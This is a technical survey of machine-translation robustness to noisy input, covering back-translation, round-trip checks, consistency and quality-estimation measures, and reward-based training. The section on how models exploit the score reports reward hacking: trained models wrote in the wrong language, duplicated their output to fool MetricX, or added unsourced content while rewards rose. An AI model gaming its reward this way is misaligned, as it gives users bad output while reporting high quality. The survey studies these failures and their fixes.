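Adding noise to the back-translated source can improve translation of clean text. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* added 24 million German news sentences to 5.2 million English-German pairs, generated their English sources in several ways, and averaged the scores over five news tests.

| English source sentences | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No back-translation | 31.0 |
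| Most probable translation found by beam search | 31.8 |
| The same, with words deleted, replaced and moved | 33.4 |
| Words drawn at random according to their probabilities | 33.5 |

According to the paper, beam search produces English so regular that the German is too easy to predict from it, and with noise the model has to learn more from each pair. Another explanation, which Bogoychev and Sennrich attribute to a 2019 study by Caswell and colleagues, is that noise may help the model recognise machine-made sentences and keep their peculiarities out of its normal translations. If so, a simple tag on those sentences would serve the same purpose, and the gain on clean text is little evidence of how well the model handles users' errors. All five tests used clean text, so they can't settle the matter.

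Noise becomes harmful when the reverse model is poor. With only 80,000 ordinary pairs, the reverse model scored 13.5 BLEU, and generating its English by random sampling gave a worse final model than using beam search. This is probably because the English was already so inaccurate that further errors removed much of its connection to the German.

### Imitating a noisy domain

A reverse model trained on edited text produces few of the typos, abbreviations and slang words that occur in real posts. A developer can insert these with a program, or train the reverse model partly on noisy text so that its output has a similar style. Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried both for French to English. They first trained a small model on about 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, then fine-tuned it on noisy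 versions of 100,000 of them.

For the inserted errors, a program went through both the French and the English text word by word. It added or dropped a letter with a probability of 4%, and inserted a common function word to imitate a grammatical error (1.5%), a swear word (0.7%) or an emoticon (0.2%).

The other method translated the French sentences into English and back into French. Both translation models were trained on TED talk transcripts and the Reddit comments in MTNT. In the tagged version, every training sentence began with a marker for the collection it came from. Vaibhav and colleagues put the Reddit marker in front of the parliamentary sentences, which made the output more informal. The target was still the original English translation. The table gives BLEU scores on Reddit comments before and after further fine-tuning on about 18,000 real Reddit pairs.

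| Fine-tuning data | Before real Reddit pairs | After real Reddit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.42 | 23.74 |
| Clean TED talks | 10.92 | 24.10 |
| Inserted errors | 13.53 | 25.05 |
| French translated to English and back | 18.71 | 24.84 |
| The same, with the Reddit marker | 20.49 | 25.75 |

On their own, the inserted errors lowered the score by 0.9 points. The misspellings on the English side may be partly responsible, since they train the model to produce misspelled translations. Vaibhav and colleagues also suspect that their program put swear words in places where people would not use them. Translating back and forth with the Reddit marker raised the score by 6.1 points, which they credit to the quality of the noise because the translation model had not yet trained on Reddit comments. But the two models that generated the noise had trained on them, so the gain still depended on real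 noisy pairs with human translations. Using those pairs directly raised the score by 9.3 points, and adding the generated noise raised it by another 2.0, so the generated noise is best seen as a supplement to the real pairs.

One French commenter complained about having a phone with a USB-C socket and needing new cables. The original model's translation began "I am an eelot with a phone in the factory" and mentioned "new words" instead of new cables. After fine-tuning on the tagged data, the model translated "idiot" and "cables" correctly but still wrote "factory", perhaps because "usb" resembles *usine*, the French word for it. A model is unlikely to learn about phone sockets from parliamentary debates, whatever their style.

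Translating into English and back also passes each sentence through two models, whose mistakes add up. A team from Baidu and Oregon State University used only one step in the 2019 robustness competition, translating clean target sentences directly into noisy source sentences. The team came third in both French-English directions. Its largest reported gain, about 3 BLEU, came from marking which collection each training sentence belonged to, and back-translation added less. According to Li and colleagues, every team in the competition used back-translation in some form.

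Noise from a translation model remains artificial because the model often spells correctly but changes the meaning, whereas people usually know what they want to say and misspell it. *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2022) gives several English versions of an Icelandic sentence about the Germans taking control and planning a large state. With beam search, all three versions say that the Germans "have taken custody". With randomly drawn words, one version begins "The Germz governmentregluru has committed suicide". No typist would produce this string, and the rest of the sentence also loses the original meaning.

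A general language model could write more realistic noise. A developer might ask it to rewrite a clean source sentence as a hurried text message and pair the result with the existing gold translation. The model could choose abbreviations that fit the context and put errors where people tend to make them. The developer would still have to check that the output kept the meaning and was noisy. The rewrites that Zogaj and colleagues generated contained fewer grammatical errors than the originals.

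Noisy examples can also go into a language model's prompt, without any training. Zhao and colleagues used a program to add typos to the examples' source sentences and left the correct answers unchanged, to show the model how to handle errors.

### Round-trip checks

A reverse model can also help judge a translation when no reference fits. In a round-trip check, the forward model translates x' and the reverse model translates the result back. If the final sentence is very different from x', at least one of the models has made an error.

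Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed this check because comparison with the original reference can make a wrong translation look right or a right one look wrong. In October 2020, Google Translate gave the same Chinese translation for "John Biden just win the election" and for a version with "lost" instead of "win". The translation of the altered sentence looks perfect when compared with the original reference, but it means the opposite of the altered sentence. An accurate reverse model would reveal the error by translating the Chinese back into a sentence in which Biden won.

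In another case, they changed a Chinese sentence about new technologies promoting development into one about high-level leadership promoting growth. The model translated the change correctly, but the BLEU score against the original reference fell from 39.2 to 2.9.

The check compares two round trips, one from the original sentence x and one from the altered sentence x':

source loss = [sim(x, x̂) − sim(x', x̂')] / sim(x, x̂)

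Here x̂ and x̂' are the sentences that come back from the two round trips, and sim is the similarity measure, in this case BLEU. Suppose the similarity is 0.50 for the original sentence and 0.20 for the altered one. The source loss is then (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.50, or 60%. Comparing the two round trips accounts for the changes that translation makes even to a clean sentence, which rarely comes back unchanged.

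A high source loss doesn't show which model made the mistake. For example, the forward model might translate "These competing principles of fairness underlie not only the political debate" perfectly, into the German sentence from the earlier example. The reverse model might then return "These conflicting interpretations of fairness are not solely based on the political debate", which differs from the source in wording and meaning only because of the reverse model's errors. Lai and colleagues give a similar case in which a program replaced the Chinese word for "huge" with the word for "light". The forward translation was good, but the reverse translation was poor. Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned their reverse model to reduce such errors, but Lai and colleagues found that the problem remained.

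Their solution is a second round trip that starts from the target language. The reverse model translates the forward model's output, y', into the source language, and the forward model translates it back, giving ŷ'. The loss is calculated in the same way, with the gold translation y as the standard of comparison:

target loss = [sim(y, ŷ) − sim(y', ŷ')] / sim(y, ŷ)

An altered sentence counts as a genuine attack only if the source loss is high and the target loss is low. A low target loss suggests that the reverse model translated y' well and that the forward model therefore caused the damage in the first round trip. In the fairness example, a good forward model would turn "based on" into *beruhen auf* instead of *zugrunde liegen*. The German would change in its round trip, so the target loss would be high and the program would discard the example. For English to German and English to French,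 the threshold for both losses was 50%.

The extra check removed about 11% of the English-French training examples, 13% of the English-German and 23% of the Chinese-English. On English-to-French social media text, training on examples that passed both checks gained 1.3 BLEU over the ordinary model. Examples that passed only one check gained 0.7, hardly better than the 0.6 from randomly replaced phrases. The program changed the target along with the source in all three cases, so these results concern the choice of examples, not the reuse of a translation.

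The second check can also discard genuine attacks. If the forward model makes a new mistake in the final translation step, the target loss is high even though the reverse model was accurate. Lai and colleagues expect this to affect few examples.

Round-trip checks work less well for typos. If the forward model correctly translates the Finnish *tumtuu* as "seems", the reverse model will return the correct spelling *tuntuu*, which the check counts as a difference. If the forward model copies *tumtuu* into its English output, the reverse model may copy it back, and the check finds no difference. A developer can avoid the first problem by comparing the result with the clean sentence, if one is available. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing words only with other correctly spelled words.

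### Using a reverse model to choose the changes

Tan, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, use a reverse model in the search for harmful changes. The aim is to find changes that damage the forward translation but leave the meaning of the source intact. The two models share one set of vectors for the source-language words, and the program adjusts only these vectors, to lower

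−λ · forward loss + (1 − λ) · reverse loss

The minus sign makes the program move the vectors so that the forward model translates worse. The other term is a constraint that keeps the vectors useful to the reverse model, which has to produce the source sentence from the gold translation. With λ at 0.8, the attack has four times the weight of the constraint. In a test of this step on Chinese and English, the forward model's score fell from 22.8 to 10.9 BLEU after 15 passes through the data, while the reverse model's fell only from 36.0 to 32.4.

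The program uses the moved vectors to alter sentences. It changes 30% of the words, deleting a fifth of these and replacing each of the others with the word whose original vector is closest to its moved vector. The forward model then trains on the altered sentences, paired with the gold translations of the originals. The reverse model doesn't remove the need for gold translations, because the method uses them in both losses and as training targets.

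The table shows how much of its clean BLEU score each model lost when 30% of the words in the test sentences were replaced with near neighbours or deleted.

| Training | Chinese, replaced | German, replaced | French, replaced | Chinese, deleted | German, deleted | French, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 44% | 50% | 63% | 74% | 74% |
| More clean sentences | 21% | 44% | 49% | 60% | 73% | 73% |
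| Near neighbours and deletions, no search | 15% | 40% | 46% | 59% | 72% | 73% |
| Search with a reverse model | 12% | 37% | 45% | 56% | 69% | 71% |

The search reduced the loss by one to three percentage points more than near neighbours and deletions alone. It is unclear how much of this came from the reverse model. In a separate test, varying λ from 0.2 to 0.8 changed BLEU by at most 0.3, which suggests that the balance between attack and constraint hardly matters. The test noise was also of the same kinds as the training noise, and Tan and colleagues left human errors for later work.

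### Training without any parallel data

For some language pairs there are hardly any gold translations, so even a reverse model has nothing to learn from. Unsupervised translation can work with separate collections of text in the two languages. A single network first learns to fill gaps in sentences from both languages, which gives it a shared set of internal vectors. It then alternates between two tasks:

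- **Denoising:** a program deletes and swaps words in a sentence, and the model restores the original in the same language.
- **Back-translation:** the model translates a sentence into the other language and then learns to recover the original from that translation. As the model improves, so do the translations it trains on.

In both tasks, the target is a sentence that a person wrote, so training never treats the model's own output as correct, even though it uses no gold translations.

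Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Adversarial Denoising Training*, added adversarial training to the denoising task. For a sentence x and its noisy version C(x), their program computes the gradient g of −log P(x | C(x)) and moves the input vectors a short distance ε in that direction:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

The model has to restore the original sentence x from C(x) + δ, where C(x) is a noisy version of x and δ is a shift the program makes in the vectors. The program can shift either the word vectors or the position vectors, which encode each word's place in the sentence. The target is always correct because it is x itself, the sentence from which the program made the noisy version.

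Sun and colleagues trained on 50 million news sentences per language. For one test they replaced 10% of the words with arbitrary ones, and for another they moved words a short distance. The results below are BLEU scores averaged over both directions of English-French and English-German.

| Training | Clean | Words replaced | Words moved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unsupervised | 33.1 | 22.1 | 23.3 | 18.8 |
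| Changed word vectors | 33.6 | 29.5 | 24.1 | 22.7 |
| Changed position vectors | 33.6 | 23.0 | 31.6 | 22.1 |
| Both kinds of change | 33.7 | 30.1 | 32.1 | 28.7 |

Adversarial training with both kinds of change recovered about 10 points when the test contained both kinds of noise. Each kind mainly protected against the matching noise, as in the experiments with scrambles and typos.

With replaced words in the input, the model trained with both kinds of change kept 89% of its clean score, compared with 67% for the ordinary model. This is surprising because Takase and Kiyono found no such benefit from moving word vectors in supervised training. The denoising task may explain the difference, because it trains the model to restore a damaged sentence and the changed vectors make that task harder. But Sun and colleagues tested replaced and reordered words, not misspellings, and both language pairs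 consist of related languages with plenty of text. The results may not carry over to typos, or to the languages that most need a method without parallel data.

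## Can a model be tested or trained without any reference translation?

Developers can test and even train a translation model without reference translations, but every substitute for the reference misses some errors. Most tests compare the model's translations of a clean and a noisy version of the same sentence. They measure how much the noise changes the output, but not whether either translation is right. Training can use a quality estimation (QE) model, which scores a translation by comparing it with the source sentence. In studies from 2025 and 2026, such training improved translation into many languages, but models also learned to produce bad translations that score highly. No study appears to have tested whether training with QE protects against noise.

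### Measuring consistency

Niu and colleagues proposed two measures of how noise affects a model. One, which they call robustness, is the share of its clean score that a model keeps on noisy text, and calculating it requires a reference translation. In their example, a model that falls from 40 BLEU to 38 has a robustness of 95%, and one that stays at 37 has a robustness of 100%.

Their other measure, consistency, compares the translations of the clean and noisy sentences and needs no gold translation. It is the harmonic mean of two BLEU scores, one computed with each translation as the reference for the other. Identical translations score 100.

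If the two translations are identical, they get the same score against any reference, so full consistency implies full robustness. But a robust model can still be inconsistent. It might translate the clean Finnish sentence as "It certainly seems probable" and the misspelled one as "It certainly seems very likely". Both are good, but the consistency score would be low.

Niu and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words from 5% to 20%, and the share of sentences with changed capitalization from 30% to 90%. Within each language pair, robustness and consistency rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98. Consistency is a less reliable guide to robustness when comparing different language pairs. With 10% of words misspelled, standard models for English to French and English to Japanese had almost the same robustness (82.0% and 81.7%), but their consistency scores were 71.6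 and 54.8.

Both measures improved when Niu and colleagues varied the segmentation of words during training. These are the results on misspelled English text:

| Segmentation in training | German, robustness | German, consistency | Finnish, robustness | Finnish, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BPE | 74% | 60.6 | 74% | 52.8 |
| Kudo's random segmentation | 80% | 66.4 | 81% | 57.5 |
| BPE-dropout | 84% | 70.7 | 87% | 63.6 |

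The improvement did not carry over to noisy text written by people. On English Reddit comments translated into French, standard BPE scored 34.2 BLEU, random segmentation 33.8 and BPE-dropout 33.4. On French restaurant reviews, the scores were 31.0, 31.4 and 31.3, respectively. Niu and colleagues suspect that their training data, with 22 million sentence pairs for French, already contained the common misspellings. They had to use reference translations for this test because the comments and reviews have no clean versions from which to compute consistency.

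A model can translate consistently and still be wrong. As with consistency training, a model that gave every sentence the same translation would score 100, and so would one that mistranslated an idiom the same way with and without a typo. A high score can even be a bad sign if the change to the source sentence altered its meaning, as when Google Translate gave the same Chinese translation for Biden winning and losing the election.

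The high correlation also comes from models trained on gold translations in the usual way. It may not hold after consistency training, which raises the score directly.

### The model's own output as the reference

*An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT* (Anastasopoulos, 2019) uses a similar measure on essays and forum posts, most of them by learners of English. The texts come with corrections but no translations. A perfectly robust system would translate the original and corrected sentences identically, so the paper uses the system's translation of the corrected sentence as the reference. It calls the resulting BLEU score faux-BLEU to distinguish it from scores based on real references.

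The tests used 218,500 sentences and the English-to-German system that had won the 2018 WMT competition. The system gave identical translations for 32% of the sentences with one error, 13% of those with two and 6% of those with three. Where the translations differed, faux-BLEU fell from about 59 for sentences with one error to about 28 for those with more than nine.

Anastasopoulos also compared the change in the translation with the change in the source:

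noise ratio = (100 − BLEU between the two translations) / (100 − BLEU between the two sources)

If the sources have a similarity of 80 and the translations a similarity of 50, the sources differ by 20 and the translations by 50, so the ratio is 2.5. The average in the experiment was about the same, so the system made the differences larger. The ratio follows from the criterion of Michel and colleagues, s + d > 1. When the clean sentence's translation is the reference, d is one minus the similarity of the two translations. The criterion is then met whenever the translations differ more than the sources do, that is, when the ratio is above 1.

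Some of these differences are not mistakes. The translations were identical for 22% of sentences with a wrongly inflected verb, but for only 6% of those with a wrong noun. Anastasopoulos notes that one can argue a translator should not be expected to change what a sentence means. If a learner writes the wrong noun and the system translates it accurately, faux-BLEU penalizes a correct translation.

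Peters and Martins replaced the comparison of wording with a QE model, COMETKiwi. It resembles COMET and also learned from human ratings, but it doesn't use a reference. Their measure is:

ΔQE = QE(clean source, clean output) − QE(clean source, noisy output)

Here "clean output" and "noisy output" mean the translations of the clean and noisy sentences. If they score 0.85 and 0.79, ΔQE is 0.06. Both scores use the clean source, so the QE model never has to process the typos in the noisy one. Two different but equally good translations should get similar scores, so ΔQE avoids the main weakness of consistency. But equally bad translations also give a ΔQE of zero, so a developer should check the clean output's score too.

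Peters and Martins also computed faux-COMET, which is COMET with the model's translation of the clean sentence as the reference. The score therefore depends heavily on that translation being right. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026), replacing the source with a wrong one lowered the average COMET score from 0.88 to 0.84, while replacing the reference with a wrong one lowered it to 0.45. Faux-COMET may give a good translation of the noisy sentence a low score if the model mistranslated the clean one.

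| Measure | What it compares | Needs a reference? | Needs a clean source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Each translation with the reference | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency, faux-BLEU, faux-COMET | The two translations with each other | No | Yes |
| Noise ratio | The change in the translation with the change in the source | No | Yes |
| ΔQE | Each translation with the clean source | No | Yes |
| Plain QE score | The noisy sentence's translation with the noisy source | No | No |

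Only a plain QE score works for a Reddit post that nobody has corrected or translated.

### Comparing translations of related sentences

Software engineers have developed tests that need neither a reference nor a noisy version of the sentence. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) credits Pesu and colleagues with the first such test for translation. TransRepair, another method in its overview, also tries to repair the errors it finds.

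He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, assume that similar sentences should have translations with similar grammatical structures. Their program works in four steps:

1. A language model replaces one noun or adjective with another that fits the context.
2. The system under test translates the original and the altered sentences.
3. A parser represents the grammar of each translation as a tree.
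4. The program reports a possible error if the trees differ by more than a set threshold.

For example, Google Translate correctly translated both "I live on campus with smart people" and the version with "cute people" into Chinese. With "tall people", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall." This test allows changes in the source's meaning because the program compares only the structure of the translations. From 200 English sentences, it found problems in Google's translations of 64 and Bing's translations of 70. About 70% of its top-ranked reports contained a real error.

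The method could also detect some damage from typos. "It certainly seems very likely" and "It will probably darken quite probably" have different structures, so the program would probably report them. It would miss a typo that made the model write "fiends" instead of "friends", because one noun replaces another.

*SemMT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2020) looks for errors of meaning in quantities and logical relations, which occur in about 17% of the 3.8 million sentences examined. The program translates a sentence into another language and back, then converts the quantities in the original and returned sentences into regular expressions, patterns that each describe a set of strings. "At least three" matches three or more repetitions of a symbol, and "at most three" matches up to three. The two sets share only the string with exactly three, so the program can calculate that the phrases differ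 greatly. SBERT, a widely used similarity model, rated two sentences as 93% similar even though one said "at least" and the other "at most".

One English sentence in their study reported that diarrheal disease had killed "more than half a million of the 5.4 million children" who died in 2017. Google's Chinese translation said more than half of the 5.4 million, about five times as many. With its new measures, SemMT found 213 errors in Google's translations, compared with 173 for other similarity measures. Like any round-trip check, SemMT can report an error that occurred only in the translation back into the source language.

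### Quality scores as a reward

QE scores can also replace the gold translation in training. The model translates a sentence several times, a QE model scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring translations more probable. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) used a version of COMETKiwi in this way. The method needs neither a gold translation nor a clean version of the sentence. Unlike consistency training, it is not limited to the model's performance on clean text, because the QE model may score a better translation above the model's usual one.

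Most recent work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Applied to a noisy sentence x', one training step would run as follows:

1. The model draws K translations of x' at random, according to its own probabilities.
2. The QE model gives each translation yᵢ a reward, rᵢ.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
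4. An update raises the probability of translations with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

The table shows a calculation with invented rewards for the misspelled Finnish sentence.

| Translation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| It certainly seems very likely | 0.8 | 1.26 |
| It seems very likely | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| It will certainly darken | 0.5 | −0.63 |
| It will probably darken quite probably | 0.4 | −1.26 |

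The update changes the model's parameters to increase

(1/K) · the sum, over all i, of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ)Aᵢ) − β · KL

ρᵢ is the new probability of yᵢ given x' divided by its probability when the model produced it. At the start of the update, ρᵢ is 1, and the gradient of each term is Aᵢ times the gradient of log P(yᵢ | x'). The step is therefore like cross-entropy training on the model's own translations, with each translation weighted by Aᵢ, which can be negative. The "clip" function keeps ρᵢ between 0.8 and 1.2, so raising the probability of a good translation by more than 20% in one update does not improve the objective further. The last term penalizes moving away from a fixed copy of the original model.

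Only differences between the rewards matter. If a typo made the QE model score all four translations 0.2 lower, the advantages would stay the same. The training goes wrong if the typo changes how the QE model ranks the translations. The training also can't teach the translation model anything it never produces. If none of Gemma 2's sampled translations of the French *stoplé* contains "please", no reward can directly make that word more probable.

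A developer can also use the scores only to rank the translations. Preference training takes a better and a worse translation of the same sentence and widens the gap between their probabilities. An even simpler method is to use the best translation as an ordinary training target.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained two sizes of NLLB on about 1,000 English sentences without their translations. The reward was the average of COMETKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how close two sentences in different languages are in meaning. Scores rose for all 13 target languages, by up to 5.03 points for traditional Chinese on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts short word sequences.

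They compared this with ordinary training on the gold translations of the same sentences, also for three passes through the data. The table shows some of the smaller model's chrF++ gains.

| Target language | Score before training | Gain with reward | Gain with gold translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 52.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Bengali | 49.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Swahili | 60.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

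The reward is therefore a fair substitute for some languages and a poor one for others. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute the Arabic result partly to COMETKiwi, which they think cannot reliably judge Arabic word forms. Many of the gains are too small for readers to notice. In blind comparisons of 50 sentence pairs per language, people preferred the new traditional Chinese translation in 68% of cases and the old one in 8%, but had no clear preference between the two in Turkish, Bengali or Polish.

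In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the Tibetan score collapsed to below 2. The sampled translations had become so similar that their rewards hardly differed, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation made trivial differences look large. With the paper's formula, which adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation, two rewards of 0.700 and 0.701 give advantages of about ±0.83, nearly as large as the ±1 from a real difference in quality. Stopping training early prevented the collapse.

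*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) trained language models on untranslated news text in 22 languages. The reward came from a QE model called MetricX, with extra checks to keep bad translations from scoring well. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the average BLEU score over 1,414 translation directions from 17.3 to 19.5. Training instead on the highest-scoring of 32 sampled translations per sentence raised it to 18.8. Human judges preferred the reward-trained model's translation in 51% of cases for English to Kannada and rated the two equal in 39%. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%.

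*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) rewards translations that agree with the model's other attempts at the same sentence, so it needs no QE model. The average COMET score across six test conditions was 0.748. Generating 32 translations of each sentence and choosing the one most similar to the rest scored 0.711 and took far more computation each time the model was used. Like consistency training, this approach can reinforce a common mistake. If most attempts at the misspelled Finnish sentence contain "darken", training rewards "darken".

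### How models exploit the score

A QE model can score bad translations highly, and training on its scores then reinforces them. When Liu and colleagues used MetricX as the only reward, the translation model soon wrote 92% of its translations in the wrong language, because MetricX hardly penalised this. For example, when the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, a Korean translation received −2.36 and an English paraphrase received −3.08, on a scale from −25 to 0 where 0 is best.

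MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and it receives all the texts joined together. A smaller model learned to exploit this by writing its translation twice in every output, so that the second copy took the place of a reference that matched the first perfectly.

To prevent such tricks, Liu and colleagues gave the lowest possible reward to any translation in the wrong language. They also added a word-alignment score, which falls if words in either the source or the translation have no counterpart in the other. The BLEU scores in the table are averages for translation from the main test languages.

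| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8% | 83 | 15.7 |
| QE only | 92% | 40 | 1.5 |
| QE and language check | 4% | 79 | 12.4 |
| QE, language check and word alignment | 4% | 65 | 18.1 |
| Gold translations, for comparison | 0% | 62 | – |

Training with the language check alone lowered BLEU because the model added words that were not in the source. xCOMET, another neural metric, still gave this version its highest score. In a separate test, raising the weight of word alignment from 0 to 20 increased BLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 but made the MetricX score slightly worse. Developers therefore need to evaluate the result with something other than the reward, preferably human judges or real references.

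Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, found a similar problem with colloquial Chinese video subtitles. The subtitles came from a speech recogniser, so this is the closest any of these experiments comes to noisy input. There were no gold translations, so the team trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. It learned to estimate a reward r for each translation, with the probability of preferring translation a to translation b given by:

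P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The reward model chose GPT-4o's translation 99.5% of the time. But when Qwen trained on the reward model's scores, the reward kept rising while the translations became worse than those from ordinary training on GPT-4o's output. Qwen had learned to add content that was not in the subtitles. The reward model was trained with only early examples of Qwen's translations, so it could not reliably score this new kind of mistake.

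Li and colleagues therefore retrained the reward model on Qwen's latest translations after each round, and trained it to predict BLEU scores. They report that this improved the translations. They call the method adversarial because the two models compete, but it doesn't search for harmful changes to the source. They had no corrected subtitles for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how the training affected errors from speech recognition.

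### Are quality scores reliable on noisy text?

QE models can miss certain kinds of errors even when the source has no noise. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) tested COMETKiwi on 1,850 pairs of English-to-Greek translations, one correct and one with an error. COMETKiwi scored the correct translation higher in 94% of all pairs, but in only 72% of those with a wrong date or time. Five models that compare the overall meaning of sentences scored the correct translation higher in 93% to 100% of the date and time pairs. LaBSE works the same way, which supports the decision to combine it with COMETKiwi in a reward.

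Slang makes the task harder. Chinese internet users often replace a swear word with harmless characters that sound similar. When one post used a phrase that literally means "grass-mud horse", ChatGPT translated it literally and Google Translate wrote "alpacas", so both translations lost the post's anger. A QE model can detect such errors only if it has learned the slang.

Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Generating Chinese Homophone Words to Probe Machine Translation Estimation Systems*, replaced the slang in 167 posts with new spellings that sound the same. They left the translations unchanged, so a reliable QE model should have given them about the same scores. They also had a translator correct the slang in the machine translations, which should have raised the scores. Larger language models were more stable under these changes than the other QE models, though a stable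 score can still be wrong.

QE models may also reward copying unknown words, a typical response to typos. Liu and colleagues found that their word-alignment score could be too high when translations copied words from the source, so their program removes passages in another language before computing the score. Without this safeguard, a reward might teach a model to copy a misspelled word such as *tumtuu* instead of translating it.

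None of these training studies compared translations of clean and misspelled versions of the same sentences before and after reward training, so the effect of reward training on robustness is unknown. A developer who adds typos with a program could have the model translate the noisy sentence x' but score the result against the clean sentence x, as ΔQE does, so that the QE model doesn't have to process noisy text. Real posts come without a clean version, so the QE model has to score translations against the noisy sentence accurately enough to rank them.

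## Do large language models still need noise training?

Large language models need noise training much less than older translation models did, at least for typing errors in widely used languages. Peters and Martins compared four systems that translate clean text almost equally well. Misspellings hurt the larger ones far less, although developers had not trained the open models specifically to resist noise. In newer tests, noise still lowers translation quality, especially for small models and languages with less training text. Correcting the source sentence before translation can prevent some of this damage and requires no gold translations.

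### Four systems under increasing noise

Peters and Martins published the final version of their study in July 2025, more than a year after posting the first. They took sentences from FLORES-200, a standard set of professionally translated texts, and damaged between 10% and 100% of the source words. Their program swapped two neighbouring letters, dropped or doubled a letter, or replaced a letter with one beside it on the keyboard. For Korean, it first broke each written syllable into separate keystrokes.

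OPUS, the oldest kind of system in the comparison, is a family of small models that mostly handle one language pair each. NLLB is larger and multilingual. Tower's developers made it by training Llama 2, a general language model, further for translation. OpenAI has not published the size or training data of GPT-3.5.

To express each model's sensitivity as one number, Peters and Martins fitted a straight line:

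COMET on noisy text − COMET on clean text ≈ slope × share of damaged words

The slope is the number of COMET points the model would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results for English to French:

| Model | Parameters | Clean COMET | Slope, swapped letters | Slope, dropped letters | Slope, doubled letters | Slope, keyboard typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 0.2 billion | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
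| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | unpublished | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

On clean text, the four models score within about one point of each other. If every word contained a swap, OPUS would lose 71 points and GPT-3.5 would lose fewer than five.

Few people make that many errors. If the linear trend also holds at the 2.2% error rate of MTNT's English comments, swaps would lower OPUS's score by 1.5 points, NLLB's by 0.5 and GPT-3.5's by only 0.1. Only OPUS's loss is clearly above 0.56 points, a difference on which human judges usually agree.

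GPT-3.5's advantage also depends on the language. Swapped letters lowered its score by between 4 and 7 points when it translated from German, French or Portuguese into English, but by 20.9 points when it translated from Korean. NLLB lost 22.9 points on the same Korean text, so the two were almost equally sensitive.

Robustness to noise can also make the remaining errors harder to notice. When Peters and Martins gave NLLB and GPT-3.5 increasingly noisy French to translate, the models kept producing fluent English even as their translations became less accurate.

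### Reddit and Twitter

The larger models also did better on social media text, but by smaller margins. For English Reddit comments translated into French, GPT-3.5 scored 81.3 COMET, Tower 80.7, NLLB 79.2 and OPUS 77.5. The best and worst models were 3.8 points apart, compared with 1.1 on clean text. The comments have no clean versions, so these scores don't isolate the effect of noise, and slang and subject matter may account for much of the difference.

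Fine-tuning on the Reddit training pairs raised OPUS to 79.4, slightly above the original NLLB, which is 14 times larger. The same fine-tuning raised NLLB to 80.9, slightly above Tower. A small model with suitable training data can therefore match a much larger model that lacks such data.

To isolate the effect of noise, Peters and Martins used MultiLexNorm, a collection of mostly Twitter posts paired with versions that people rewrote in standard spelling. In the 1,967 English posts, 6.9% of the words are non-standard. The collection has no reference translations, so they measured ΔQE, the drop in a reference-free quality score between the clean and noisy versions. Multiplied by 100, the drop for English to German was 6.5 for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. The models rank in the same order as with artificial swaps, but OPUS lost between five and six times as much as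 GPT-3.5, compared with 19 times as much with the swaps. The scales differ, so the ratios are only roughly comparable.

In three of four language directions, NLLB's translations of the two versions shared more wording than Tower's, so a test that only compared wording would have favoured NLLB. But Tower's translations usually stayed closer in meaning, and Tower lost less quality in all four directions.

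*Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* warns that COMET often fails to capture style and non-standard expressions, so COMET scores on such text may also not reflect the loss of slang and tone. General language models can also fail in ways unrelated to spelling. When Nishimwe and colleagues tested three of them without style guidelines, NLLB scored up to 10 COMET points higher than the language models on a collection of French tweets, many of which begin with lists of user names.

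### Correcting the source first

A developer can run a spelling corrector on the input instead of training the translation model on noise. In the Finnish example, the corrector would change *tumtuu* back to *tuntuu*, and the model would translate an ordinary sentence.

A corrector learns from pairs of noisy and clean text in a single language. A program can create these pairs by adding errors to clean text, and the target is always correct because it is the original sentence. Training requires no translations, and the same English corrector works for every target language. It also works with commercial models that developers cannot retrain.

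The main risk is that the corrector changes correct text, for example from "nackt" to "nacht" where the writer meant "naked". The translation model then receives a clean sentence with the wrong meaning and no sign of the change.

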